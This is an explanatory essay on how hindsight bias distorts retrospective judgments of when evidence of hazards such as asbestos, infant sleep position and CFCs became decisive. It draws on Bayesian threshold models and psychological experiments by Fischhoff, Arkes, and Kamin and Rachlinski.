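# Hindsight bias in dating when evidence of a hazard became decisive

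## What it means for evidence of a hazard to become decisive

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more foreseeable than people without that knowledge do. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, in settings from elections to medical diagnosis. It can also affect how historians, lawyers and policy analysts date the point at which evidence of a hazard became decisive. They look back at asbestos, tobacco or the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, name a year in which the danger was clear, and count how long governments and companies then took to act. They choose that year knowing the outcome, which the people who had to judge the evidence at the time did not know. People now disagree about whether the evidence of serious risk from artificial intelligence is already decisive, and nobody knows the outcome.

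The year in which evidence of a hazard became decisive can depend on which comparison is used. For several decades of the twentieth century, many childcare books recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts, a position that raises the risk of sudden infant death. In *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005) pooled the old studies in order of publication to see when the combined result first became statistically significant, a method called cumulative meta-analysis. The extra risk for front sleepers was significant by 1970 when they were compared with babies on their backs, but not until 1986 when they were compared with all other babies. A critic of the medical profession can therefore cite 1970 and a defender can cite 1986 without either misstating the facts.

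### Five events behind one phrase

Analysts who write that the evidence was clear by a certain year may have any of five events in mind.

| Event | What happens | Who decides that it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | Someone reports a sign of the hazard that a later analyst accepts as serious | The later analyst |
| First statistically significant result | A study, or a pooled set of studies, passes a conventional test against chance | Whoever chooses the comparison and runs the test |
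| Majority expert opinion | Most specialists come to believe that the hazard is real | The specialists, if anyone recorded their views |
| Official finding | A government or scientific body declares the hazard established | That body |
| Legal foreseeability | A defendant knew, or ought to have known, of the risk | A court, often many years later |

The date that a court settles on has a name of its own, the date of knowledge.

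The first report of a hazard and the official response to it can be decades apart. The earliest report in Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026), a research summary from a British charity, dates from 1944, while the British government's campaign to put babies to sleep on their backs began in November 1991. The start date is the date from which an analyst counts the delay, and the response lag is the time from that date to a named institutional action. In this case, the response lag is 47 years if the start date is 1944, but only five if it is 1986.

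First credible warnings are especially prone to hindsight bias because someone has to identify them afterwards. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a volume of case histories from the European Environment Agency, asked its expert contributors to identify the dates of early warnings for each hazard. Its preface dates the first "clear and credible" warning about asbestos to 1898. For chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, it gives 1974, though it notes that some people may see important clues before then.

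The same preface describes mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos dust, as a surprise to everyone. This is consistent with a clear warning in 1898 because asbestos causes several diseases, and the volume's asbestos chapter covers the early warnings about asbestosis, about lung and other cancers, and about mesothelioma separately. A date for "the asbestos hazard" means little unless the analyst says which harm it refers to.

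### Hindsight bias and the errors close to it

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of a field of more than 800 papers, illustrates the bias with a voter who, in August 2008, gave Barack Obama about a 60% chance of winning the presidency. After Obama's victory in November, the voter concludes that the chance in August must have been at least 80%. The review divides the bias into three levels. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier forecast, inevitability is the belief that events could not have gone otherwise, and foreseeability is the belief that one could personally have seen the outcome coming. Memory distortion matters little for dating hazards, because a historian writing about the 1930s has no forecast of their own from that time to misremember. Inevitability matters a good deal, because an analyst who knows the outcome reads a run of early findings as pointing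 only to it, and can then easily believe that any competent person would have seen it coming.

Outcome bias is the error of judging a past decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, distinguish it from hindsight bias with the example of a risky operation that ends in the patient's death. An observer who now thinks the death was easy to foresee shows hindsight bias, while one who thinks worse of the surgeon or the decision to operate because the patient died shows outcome bias. Either can occur without the other. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told their subjects the exact chance of death, so the subjects had no need to judge how foreseeable it was, but they still rated decisions lower when they ended badly.

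Outcome bias can also lead people to judge caution too harshly. When a warning turns out to be a false alarm, people tend to call the precautions it prompted a waste, though those precautions may have been sensible given the evidence at the time.

In 1970 the American historian David Hackett Fischer named the historian's fallacy, the assumption that people in the past had the information we have. His example was the attack on Pearl Harbor, which looks predictable if we list the signs that pointed to it and forget the many that pointed elsewhere. Roberta Wohlstetter, whose analysis of Pearl Harbor Fischer drew on, wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear" (quoted by History News Network). Before the attack, American officials also had reports suggesting a move against the Panama Canal, and only afterward could they tell that those reports were irrelevant.

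An analyst can guard against much of the historian's fallacy by checking when each document appeared and who read it, but this does not remove hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey point out that in the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, which established the effect, the people who knew the outcome otherwise had the same information as the people whose judgments they had to estimate. An asbestos historian could therefore use only papers in print by 1930, date them all correctly, and still find them more alarming than a reader in 1930 had reason to.

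In *Bound to Happen*, Mukharji and Zeckhauser (2019) add explanation bias, the tendency of historical accounts to trace a clear causal path to an event that forecasters at the time would have called very uncertain. They describe it as overconfidence, after the event, in one particular account of why it happened, whereas hindsight bias is overconfidence that one had foreseen the outcome.

To illustrate the bias, Mukharji and Zeckhauser counted articles in three American newspapers in the 30 days before and the 30 days after the 2016 presidential election. Articles that mentioned working-class men, whom commentators expected to help Donald Trump, rose from 97 to 182. Articles that mentioned suburban women, whom commentators expected to help Hillary Clinton, fell from 87 to 50. The test is rough, because reporters had new information from turnout figures and exit polls after the vote, and because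 the researchers counted search hits without reading the articles to see which offered an explanation. They accept that exit polls should refine the story, but think it odd that such a narrow victory changed it so much.

In histories of hazards, this bias tends to enter after the analyst has chosen a date. Once analysts decide that the danger was clear in a given year, they have to explain the delay that followed. They may blame corporate deceit or official timidity before testing more ordinary explanations, such as poor data or a rival theory of the disease. Deceit is sometimes the right explanation, but the length of the delay it has to explain depends on the date chosen.

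### A model of the date

Evidence of a hazard is decisive when it is strong enough to justify a stated conclusion or action under a stated standard of proof. Elementary probability makes this definition exact and shows where hindsight bias enters.

Begin with the probability that a contemporary gives to the hazard before any study appears, and write it as odds. A probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. The likelihood ratio of a finding is how much more probable the finding is if the hazard is real than if it is not. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

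posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of study 1 × likelihood ratio of study 2 × …

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds.

A probability alone does not settle what to do. Suppose that acting costs C whether or not the hazard is real, and that it prevents a loss L if the hazard is real. If p is the probability that the hazard is real, doing nothing carries an expected loss of p × L. Acting is worth its cost when p × L is greater than C, which is to say when

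p > C / L

The action threshold is C/L, the cost of a restriction divided by the harm it would prevent. A restriction that costs 10 million euros and would prevent 100 million euros of harm is worth imposing once the probability of that harm passes 10%. If it would prevent only 20 million, the threshold is 50%. Edwards, a writer on decision analysis whom Baron and Hershey quote, stated the same principle when he wrote that the evaluation of a decision "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

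Under this rule, a 95% threshold makes sense only when the loss barely exceeds the cost of preventing it. Someone who wants 95% certainty before restricting a substance that might kill thousands is probably applying a standard meant for deciding what to write in a textbook.

If a hazard has a prior probability of 2% and one new study appears each year, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds after the first study are 0.0204 × 3, or 0.061, a probability of just under 6%. The left-hand column of probabilities below continues this calculation for seven years. The other two columns show the probabilities that two later analysts reach from the same seven studies. One unknowingly starts from a prior of 50%. The other keeps the prior of 2% but reads each study as if its likelihood ratio were 5.

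| Studies so far | Contemporary (prior 2%, ratio 3) | Analyst with inflated prior (50%, ratio 3) | Analyst with inflated ratio (2%, ratio 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 5.8% | 75% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 90% | 33.8% |
| 3 | 35.5% | 96.4% | 71.8% |
| 4 | 62.3% | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 99.6% | 98.5% |
| 6 | 93.7% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 97.8% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

The contemporary's probability passes 10% in year 2, 50% in year 4 and 95% in year 7. Even without any bias, three people who agree about every study can therefore give dates up to five years apart because they apply different standards of proof. With the inflated prior, the analyst's probability passes 95% in year 3, and the analyst will accuse the contemporaries of overlooking decisive evidence for four years. With the inflated ratio, it passes 95% in year 5.

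The effects of the two mistakes vary differently with the threshold. Raising the prior from 2% to 50% multiplies the odds by 49, so at every threshold the analyst needs about three and a half fewer studies of ratio 3. Inflating the ratio shortens the wait to about 68% of its true length, so it shifts the date most when the wait is long. It makes no difference at the 10% threshold, which the contemporary and the analyst both cross in year 2. A dispute about when a cheap precaution was first justified is therefore likely to depend much more on how plausible the hazard seemed before the studies than on how well anyone read them.

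*Hindsight bias redefined*, which reports four experiments with videos and short stories, treats the bias as the difference between two curves of likelihood over time, one drawn in foresight and one in hindsight. The date when evidence became decisive is the point where such a curve crosses a threshold, so a higher curve gives an earlier date.

Hindsight may change the likelihood ratios that an analyst assigns to the evidence. Baron and Hershey report that Fischhoff's subjects rated the relevance of each item in a story differently depending on the ending they had heard. Hindsight may also affect which evidence the analyst remembers. According to Roese and Vohs, learning an outcome strengthens memories that fit it and leaves the rest inactive. For an analyst who knows that a hazard proved real, the rest would include the reassuring studies. Suppose the probability of a hazard starts at 2%,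 and ten studies then appear, seven with a ratio of 3 in favour of the hazard and three with a ratio of 3 against it. The three reassuring studies cancel three of the others, and the remaining four raise the probability to 62%. An analyst who forgets the reassuring studies would put it at 98%.

The inflated prior may come from seeing a case alongside others in which the warnings proved correct. The European Environment Agency told its authors to judge by the "spirit of the times" and not by modern hindsight, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The agency also looked for false positives, cases in which precautions had later proved unnecessary, but found none strong enough to include. A reader who has learned about early warnings from a volume in which they all came true will not naturally give the next warning a prior of 2%.

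Knowing the death toll can shift the date even when the probabilities don't change, because it changes the value the analyst uses for L. If contemporaries had good reason to think the loss would be twice the cost of acting, their threshold was 50% and they should have acted in year 4. An analyst who has since learned that the loss was ten times the cost will apply a threshold of 10% and conclude that they should have acted in year 2.

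The model also shows why a first significant result should not be treated as proof. A conventional test gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. If it detects a real hazard 80% of the time, a significant result has a likelihood ratio of 16 (0.80/0.05), which raises a prior probability of 2% to about 25%. That is more than enough to justify a cheap precaution, but well short of "more likely than not". Significance at the 5% level is often mistaken for a 95% probability that the hazard is real, which in this example is about 70 percentage points too high.

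Real cases depart from these assumptions. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the studies' results are independent of one another both when the hazard is real and when it is not. Seven studies that share a faulty method provide less evidence than seven independent ones. The threshold also assumes that acting prevents the whole loss, and it doubles if acting prevents only half. Finally, the threshold omits the value of waiting a year for a better study.

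A more basic problem with the 2% prior is that people can assign a probability only to a hazard they have thought of. Mukharji and Zeckhauser use "uncertainty" for situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, and "ignorance" for situations in which no one has thought of the outcome. The European Environment Agency also concludes that some of the harms in its case studies could not have been foreseen. An analyst who knows the answer already has the hypothesis, and can then find support for it in observations that nobody at the time had reason to connect.

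### What hindsight may legitimately add

According to Roese and Vohs, what people learn from an outcome is useful for present and future action, but may mislead them when they use it to judge a past decision. In their example, a physician misses a tumour on an X-ray that looks normal to the unaided eye. A second physician, who has seen a more recent X-ray with an unmistakable growth, testifies that the tumour was visible all along. Any doctor should use the newer X-ray to treat the patient, but it is a bad guide to what the first physician could have seen.

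Some later knowledge should change the account of the past, and hidden documents are the clearest example. Mukharji and Zeckhauser describe how Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis overstated his role and presented him as a voice for restraint. His biographer Arthur Schlesinger, relying on Kennedy's papers, repeated the story in 1978, and President Kennedy's secret tapes corrected it when they were later released. Similarly, a company memorandum found in litigation may show that a manufacturer's staff had measured the harm years before anyone outside did. The analyst should then change their view of the manufacturer, but not of what a factory inspector or a family doctor could have concluded, since neither of them saw the memorandum.

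The date when evidence became decisive can also depend on whether the reader knows that its source was reliable. Suppose, in the model, that contemporaries cannot tell whether the method behind each year's study is sound or worthless, and give even chances to each. A sound method yields a positive finding 60% of the time if the hazard is real and 20% of the time if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 3. A worthless method yields a positive finding 40% of the time in either case, a ratio of 1. Contemporaries should therefore average the two, which gives 50% against 30%, a ratio of about 1.7. If each study comes from a different untried source, a run of positive findings raises the probability of the hazard from 2% to above 95% in year 14. A later analyst who has learned that every method was sound can use a ratio of 3 for each study, which moves the date to year 7. Year 7 is correct as a description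 of the evidence itself, but a reasonable reader at the time could not have passed 95% until year 14.

Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, presses the case for hindsight much further. He is a philosopher, and he defines the supposed bias formally. Let H be the claim that turned out true, let S be the degree to which the evidence of people at the time supported H, and let t be any chosen level of support. Someone shows hindsight bias if

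P(S > t | H) > P(S > t)

Learning that H is true makes that person more confident that the old evidence strongly supported it. Hedden argues that a rational person should often respond this way, for two reasons. First, evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so the truth of H suggests that evidence the person has not seen supported H. Second, even a person who has seen all the evidence may be unsure how strongly it supports H, and learning that H is true suggests that the support was stronger.

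He illustrates the point about strength with an example of a chemical and a rare cancer. An analyst has the raw data but cannot remember how to write one step of the statistical formula. The formula gives a 0.999 probability of cancer after exposure if the step is written one way and 0.001 if it is written the other way. The analyst considers both versions equally likely, and so puts the chance that a given exposed person will get the cancer at one half. If that person then gets it, the analyst should be almost sure that 0.999 was the right answer, and hence that the data had been strong evidence of cancer from the start.

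The argument is sound, and it rules out the simple view that any shift after learning the outcome is a mistake, but it is much less useful for dating a hazard. The outcome is a weaker clue about unseen evidence when the record is more complete, and for published science an analyst can often read nearly everything that contemporaries could. The chemical example also shows that a single date combines what the data supported with what contemporaries could justifiably conclude from them. The data supported a probability of 0.999, but a contemporary with the same data and the same gap in their statistics would have been right to say one half, and could not have done better until the case of cancer occurred.

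Hedden also grants that people may shift further than the outcome warrants, or shift because they want closure or to protect their self-esteem. The size of the warranted shift depends on how uncertain the analyst initially was about the old evidence, which retrospective histories seldom report.

Baron and Hershey wrote in 1988 that if people know only the outcome, they can reasonably suspect that a bad one followed from a bad decision. They designed their experiments so that this reasoning would not apply. The legal scholar Maggie Wittlin argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that bad outcomes can count as evidence of bad decision-making, whereas courts have mostly worried about keeping them from jurors. The argument seems right for a driver whose speed nobody recorded, but it is weaker for a regulator whose files are open, because the decision can be judged from the files.

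### Four senses of available evidence

Writers on hazards often say that the evidence was available by a certain year. "Available" can mean that the evidence existed, that someone had published it, that the decision-maker knew of it, or that somebody could have gathered it.

Evidence may exist for years before it appears in print. Gilbert and colleagues found that several investigators collected data on infant sleeping position during the 1970s but published nothing on it until 1986 or later. Their own date of 1970 depends partly on a study whose separate figures for babies on their backs and on their sides appeared only in 1972, as a bar chart. The study's author gave them the exact numbers decades later. If every study in the worked example had taken two years to reach print, the existing evidence would have passed 95% in year 7 and the published evidence in year 9.

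A minister may not have read a published paper, and a company may know things it never publishes, so a decision-maker may have known less or more than was in print. Baron and Hershey distinguish three kinds of information. Actor Information is what only the decision-maker knew at the time. Judge Information is what only the person evaluating the decision knows, above all the outcome. Joint Information is what both know. A fair verdict on the decision rests on Actor Information and Joint Information. The historian's fallacy is to assume that the decision-maker had Judge Information. A history written only from published papers leaves out Actor Information, which benefits any firm that kept its results private.

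Evidence that somebody could have gathered is the hardest of these to date, because no record of it exists. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), a slide presentation by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment on the European volumes, separates what is known from what could be known "given available tools and scientific complexity". An analyst who asks what could have been known in 1935 has to imagine a study that nobody ran, and already knows that it would have found something. Contemporaries, however, would have expected the study to come back negative about four times in five, if they had put the probability of a hazard at 2% and used a method that gives a positive finding 60% of the time when a hazard is real and 20% of the time when it is not.

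That expectation does not excuse them from running the study. An inexpensive study may be worth doing even at a probability of 2% if the possible loss is large enough, just as a cheap precaution may be. The law in many countries partly allows for this because, as Roese and Vohs note, it judges defendants by what they could reasonably have known when they acted. A firm that deliberately avoided testing its product could reasonably have known more than it did.

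## Experiments on how knowing the outcome changes judgment

An analyst who sets the prior or the likelihood ratios too high in the model above will conclude that the evidence became decisive earlier than it did. Psychologists have measured how much knowing an outcome raises people's estimates of how likely it was. They usually give the same account of an event to two groups, only one of which knows how it ended, and compare their estimates.

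### Short histories with different endings

Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) reports three experiments. In the best-known part of the first, 100 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem read a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage included facts favoring each side. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and knew how to raid in mountains, while the older British commanders were used to fighting on plains.

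Twenty students read only the passage. Four more groups of 20 also read an added sentence saying which of four outcomes had occurred. The sentence named a different outcome for each group, so it was false for three of them. Every student then estimated the probability of each outcome based on the passage.

| Outcome | Estimate by students who knew no outcome | Estimate by students who believed that this outcome had happened |
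|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff repeated the exercise with Hebrew-speaking students, and with accounts of a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and of two psychotherapy cases. That made 24 comparisons like the four in the table. In all 24, students who believed that the outcome had happened gave higher estimates, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average.

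Believing that an outcome had happened multiplied the odds people gave it by 1.96 on average and by 3.5 at most. Suppose an analyst in the model inflates the contemporary's odds by the average factor. If the prior is 2% and one study appears each year with a likelihood ratio of 3, the analyst's probability passes 10% in year 1, 50% in year 3 and 95% in year 6, each one year before the contemporary's. A factor of 3.5 gives the same dates.

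A bias of the size that Fischhoff measured therefore raises the odds about as much as one study would. That hardly changes the date in a field where papers appear every month, but it could move the date by a decade for a hazard that researchers rarely examined. The bias is also far smaller than the error from starting with a prior of 50%, which multiplied the odds by 49. But it may be larger for hazards that seemed far-fetched. Fischhoff found that the less likely an outcome had seemed in foresight, the more its odds rose, and none of the outcomes had a foresight estimate below 6.3%.

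Students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Hebrew-speaking students gave it 5.78 if they believed the British had won, 4.11 if they believed the Gurkhas had won, and 4.28 if they knew no outcome. A historian who decides which old papers about a hazard were important makes the same kind of rating.

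None of this proves an error, because, as Hedden argues, people can reasonably learn something about old evidence from an outcome. Fischhoff's second experiment addressed this by asking eighty students who had read an outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome still exceeded those of students who knew no outcome in 13 of 16 comparisons. The average excess was 9.2 points, not significantly less than the 10.8 in the first experiment.

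In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere had answered. Some of the 94 had read an outcome and knew that the students elsewhere had not. Their guesses were still higher than those of students who knew no outcome in 14 of 16 comparisons, and 8.7 points higher on average. An analyst who asks what contemporaries should have concluded is doing much the same task.

The Gurkha war, which later writers cite most often, gave the weakest results in the second experiment. Students who were told that the British had won, and tried to ignore it, put the probability of a British victory at 29.8%, against 29.4% in the foresight group. For two of the other three outcomes, students who were told the outcome rated it slightly less likely than the foresight group did. Fischhoff attributed this to sampling error.

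### Misremembered forecasts

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) studied predictions about President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before each trip, Israeli students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months later, they were unexpectedly asked to reproduce their figures.

About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The proportion was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. On the line Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the median answers, an original estimate of 20% was remembered as about 61% if the student thought the event had happened, and as about 20% if the student thought it had not. The bias was much weaker for events that had not happened. Only 57% of students showed it, a proportion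 that chance could easily explain.

In histories of hazards, this kind of error matters mainly when historians interview people who were there. A retired factory inspector who recalls in 1970 that everyone knew about the dust in 1935 may be sincere but wrong. People may also err in the opposite direction. According to Roese and Vohs, people who feel they had control over a bad outcome tend to say they could never have foreseen it, while bystanders say they knew it would happen. If that holds for hazards, former managers and regulators will tend to date the decisive evidence too late, and observers with no responsibility will tend to date it too early.

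### Scientific results, diagnoses and a flood

Paul Slovic and Fischhoff studied judgments of scientific findings in 1977. They described a study and its first result, then asked people how likely the result was to recur if the study were repeated. People who believed that the result had already occurred thought it more likely to recur than people who only imagined it. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen, Kwan and colleagues repeated the first of these experiments with 608 people. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives the average effect as d = 0.40, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations between the two groups' averages.

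The same problem arises when someone reads an early paper on a hazard. A later reader knows that other researchers confirmed the finding and may think the first paper should have been enough to establish it, but readers at the time did not know whether the result would hold up.

Doctors also show hindsight bias. Hal Arkes and colleagues (1981) gave 75 physicians the case history of a 37-year-old bartender with a hot, swollen knee who developed similar symptoms in a wrist and the other knee a few days later. A foresight group estimated the probabilities of four diagnoses. Four other groups were each told at the start that a different one of the four was correct, then estimated the probabilities as if diagnosing the patient independently.

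The bias appeared for only two of the diagnoses, hepatitis and a form of arthritis that follows a streptococcal infection. The foresight group had rated these the least likely, and the groups who believed them correct gave them probabilities two to three times as high. Knowing the answer made little difference for the more likely diagnoses, Reiter's syndrome (44% in the foresight group) and gout (29%). This fits Fischhoff's finding that unlikely outcomes have the largest effect, and suggests that hindsight distorts the record most for hazards that specialists once dismissed, which are also the cases that later critics find most scandalous.

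An experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) comes closest to the task of dating decisive evidence, because it used a stated threshold for action. *Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) describes the design. Debris can collect under a city's new drawbridge in winter and cause a flood upstream unless an operator is there to raise the bridge. One group imagined they were planners deciding whether to pay for a winter operator, and their instructions led them to say yes if they put the chance of a flood above 10%. A second group imagined they were jurors. They had the same background information but also knew that the city had hired nobody and that a flood had damaged a bakery. Their instructions encouraged them to hold the city responsible if the chance beforehand had been above 10%.

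Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Hindsight bias* (2007) reports that 76% of the planners thought a flood too unlikely to justify precautions, while 57% of the jurors thought it likely enough to make the city negligent. The share who put the danger above the threshold was therefore 24% among the planners and 57% among the jurors. If the estimates in both groups followed a bell curve, the groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for this field.

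Knowledge of the flood may not explain the whole difference between the groups. They had different roles and answered different questions, and a juror thinking about a ruined bakery may not treat 10% the same way as a planner thinking about an operator's wages. Sanchirico also argues, as Baron and Hershey did, that a bad outcome can be fair evidence of what other people knew. This argument is weaker for this experiment, because both groups had the same description of the risk.

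### The average effect and the attempts to repeat it

Guilbault and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies of hindsight bias and found an average effect size (d) of 0.39. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) had earlier found an average correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. If one person who knows the outcome and one who does not are chosen at random, a d of 0.39 means that the person who knows it will give it the higher probability about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if knowing the outcome had no effect. The two groups' estimates therefore overlap a great deal, even though their averages differ.

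FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's second experiment and two failed ones. The successful one is the other half of the work by Chen and colleagues, with 890 people and a d of 0.60. In one of the failed ones, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil, following a plan they had published beforehand. They found no significant difference between hindsight and foresight judgments, and a d of only 0.12 when they combined all the comparisons. The 95% interval in their abstract, 0.07 to 0.37, is not centred on 0.12 and excludes zero, so it may contain a misprint.

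The second failed replication, which FORRT lists under the name Pinto (2024), had nearly the same aim and result as the Brazilian study and may be an earlier version of it. If so, there is one large successful replication and one smaller failed one. Weighted by sample size, their effects average about 0.44, close to the figure from the older literature. This crude average gives little reason to doubt that the effect is real. The Brazilian result suggests that the effect varies a good deal with the people and the material, and that an analyst should not assume a fixed correction for it.

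### How knowledge of the outcome changes a judgment

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for hindsight bias, and more than one may operate at once. One is that learning the outcome strengthens memories that fit it. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Linda Carli (1999) in which people read about a romantic encounter, and some read a version that ended in rape. A week later, those who had read that version misremembered earlier details in ways that fitted the ending, while the others remembered something more like an ordinary evening.

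This updating of memory is partly a by-product of learning. Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023) found that people who learned the true populations of some countries also showed hindsight bias about other countries, and made better estimates for countries they had not yet judged. An analyst who has studied ten hazards will probably judge the next one better than a beginner would, but may find it harder to imagine how a beginner saw the first hazard.

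A second mechanism is that people reinterpret evidence to make a coherent story. Fischhoff compared this to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have got lost. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, whom Roese and Vohs cite, argued that people looking forward can see that many causes may lead to many results, but looking back they focus on the one result that occurred and ask what led to it. Outcomes with a simple causal explanation produce more bias than ambiguous ones, and a surprising outcome can produce even more once people have found an explanation that removes the surprise. Medical research supplies such explanations for many hazards. Once a reader knows how a fibre or chemical damages the body, a puzzling set of earlier case reports looks much less puzzling.

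People can also mistake the ease of explaining an outcome for evidence that it was predictable. In a series of experiments by Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and others, some people had to give two reasons why an event had turned out as it did, and others ten. Those who gave two showed more hindsight bias, because two reasons came easily and ten did not. The effect disappeared when the researchers led people to attribute the ease or difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. An easily followed history of a hazard may therefore make an early date for decisive evidence seem more convincing without adding any support for it.

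Roese and Vohs also note that people with a strong need to see the world as orderly tend to show more of the bias, perhaps because they find it uncomfortable to think that a disaster was hard to foresee.

### What reduces the bias and what does not

Telling people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Kamin and Rachlinski told a third group about the flood and explicitly instructed them to avoid hindsight bias. In that group, 56% found the city negligent, compared with 57% of those who knew about the flood but received no such instructions. Students in Fischhoff's second experiment did hardly any better when they tried to ignore the outcome. Authors can usefully state in a preface that they will judge people by the knowledge of their own time, but these results give no reason to think they will meet that standard.

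People show less hindsight bias when they argue for an outcome that did not occur. Slovic and Fischhoff reported an early version of this remedy, and Arkes and colleagues tested it on doctors in 1988. The doctors read a patient's symptoms, considered several diagnoses and then learned which was right. Some also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been correct. They showed less hindsight bias than the rest, though it did not disappear. Roese and Vohs report similar results from accounting, law and policy analysis.

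The recommended limit is two or three alternative outcomes. People who struggle to produce a long list may take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were never plausible, and end up more biased than before. For a hazard, an analyst might write just the best case that a sceptic could have made in 1935, using only work published by then.

Imagining only that events could have ended differently tends to reduce the bias, but imagining a specific change that would have altered the ending can increase it, because the change supplies a cause. In Roese and Vohs's example, someone who thinks "if she had trained harder, she would have won the match" has a neat explanation for the defeat. Histories of hazards often contain the second kind of reasoning. A chapter that correctly calculates how many lives a ban in 1930 would have saved may still leave readers surer that the case for a ban was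 obvious at the time.

The evidence on expertise is mixed. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among experts, while Guilbault and colleagues, who used more studies and a stricter definition of an expert, found no relation. Experience may help only with some cases. Dawson and colleagues (1988) studied hospital conferences where doctors discuss a case before hearing the pathologist's answer. Less experienced doctors showed the bias on both easy and difficult cases, while more experienced doctors showed it only on the easy ones. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence says, based on insiders' observations and not an experiment, that the results on misremembered forecasts match the experience of intelligence analysts, who rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by events.

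Scientists often preregister their studies, writing down their predictions and methods before seeing the data, and one argument for doing so is that it protects them from hindsight bias. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) tested this argument in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, using 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* that those who had preregistered found their results neither more nor less expected than those who had not (the correlation was −0.01). Blank and his colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. The study is weak evidence that preregistration has no effect, because it relied on researchers' own reports of their expectations and the researchers had chosen whether to preregister. It still gives some reason to doubt that everyone who knows a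 result thinks it was obvious.

A written forecast is also useful, whatever its effect on the forecaster, because other people can read it later and see how likely the event seemed beforehand. They cannot recover this through hindsight, however careful they are.

### From the laboratory to the archive

Fischhoff's students spent 20 to 30 minutes on a questionnaire about events they knew nothing else about, whereas a historian of asbestos may spend years reading thousands of documents. No published experiment seems to have compared professional historians who knew the outcome of a hazard with equally qualified historians who did not, and the second group would be hard to find. The closest evidence comes from doctors, who are experts but judged single cases from short summaries.

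In a later essay, *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, Fischhoff wrote that people who study the past professionally show these biases as well as lay people. He drew on psychological research and on what historians have written about their craft, which makes the claim plausible but doesn't show how large the effect is among them. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig also uses historians as an example, citing the changing reputation of the polar explorer Robert Falcon Scott. Britain hailed Scott as a hero after he died returning from the South Pole in 1912. Decades later, the historian Roland Huntford asked why Scott's men had hauled their own sledge and why they were so poorly prepared for the cold. Hindsight may have made those questions harsher, but Scott's critics can also compare his party with Amundsen's, which reached the Pole about a month earlier and came back, without relying on hindsight.

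Long work in an archive could reduce the bias, because historians read reassuring reports as well as alarming ones and see rival theories set out by people who believed them. This resembles the exercise of arguing for the other outcome. Archival work could also increase the bias, because a historian's job is to produce the kind of coherent explanation that makes an outcome seem inevitable. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger.

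The experiments also hold the evidence constant, whereas an analyst of a real hazard must first choose which evidence to consider. Fischhoff describes how people looking for a pattern focus mainly on cases where both parts of it occurred, such as rain after cloud-seeding, and neglect dry days after cloud-seeding and rain without it. The same habit would lead an analyst to collect warnings that preceded a disaster and leave out similar warnings that were not followed by one. In Fischhoff's stock-market example, analysts treat one chart pattern as a sign of resistance to a price rise and another as a sign of support for one, but the two charts were essentially identical until each price moved sharply.

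Engineers had signs of trouble with the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, and replacing the seals would have cost little compared with losing the shuttle. Yudkowsky argues that nobody knew beforehand that the seals were the problem to fix, so a fair estimate of the cost has to include acting on every other warning that looked equally serious at the time. In terms of the action threshold, if one in 20 such warnings is real, acting on all 20 has to cost less than the loss from the one. An analyst who compares the cost of a single repair with the loss of the shuttle has in effect set the probability to 100%. This argument does not excuse ignoring the seals, since acting on all 20 warnings may still have been worthwhile.

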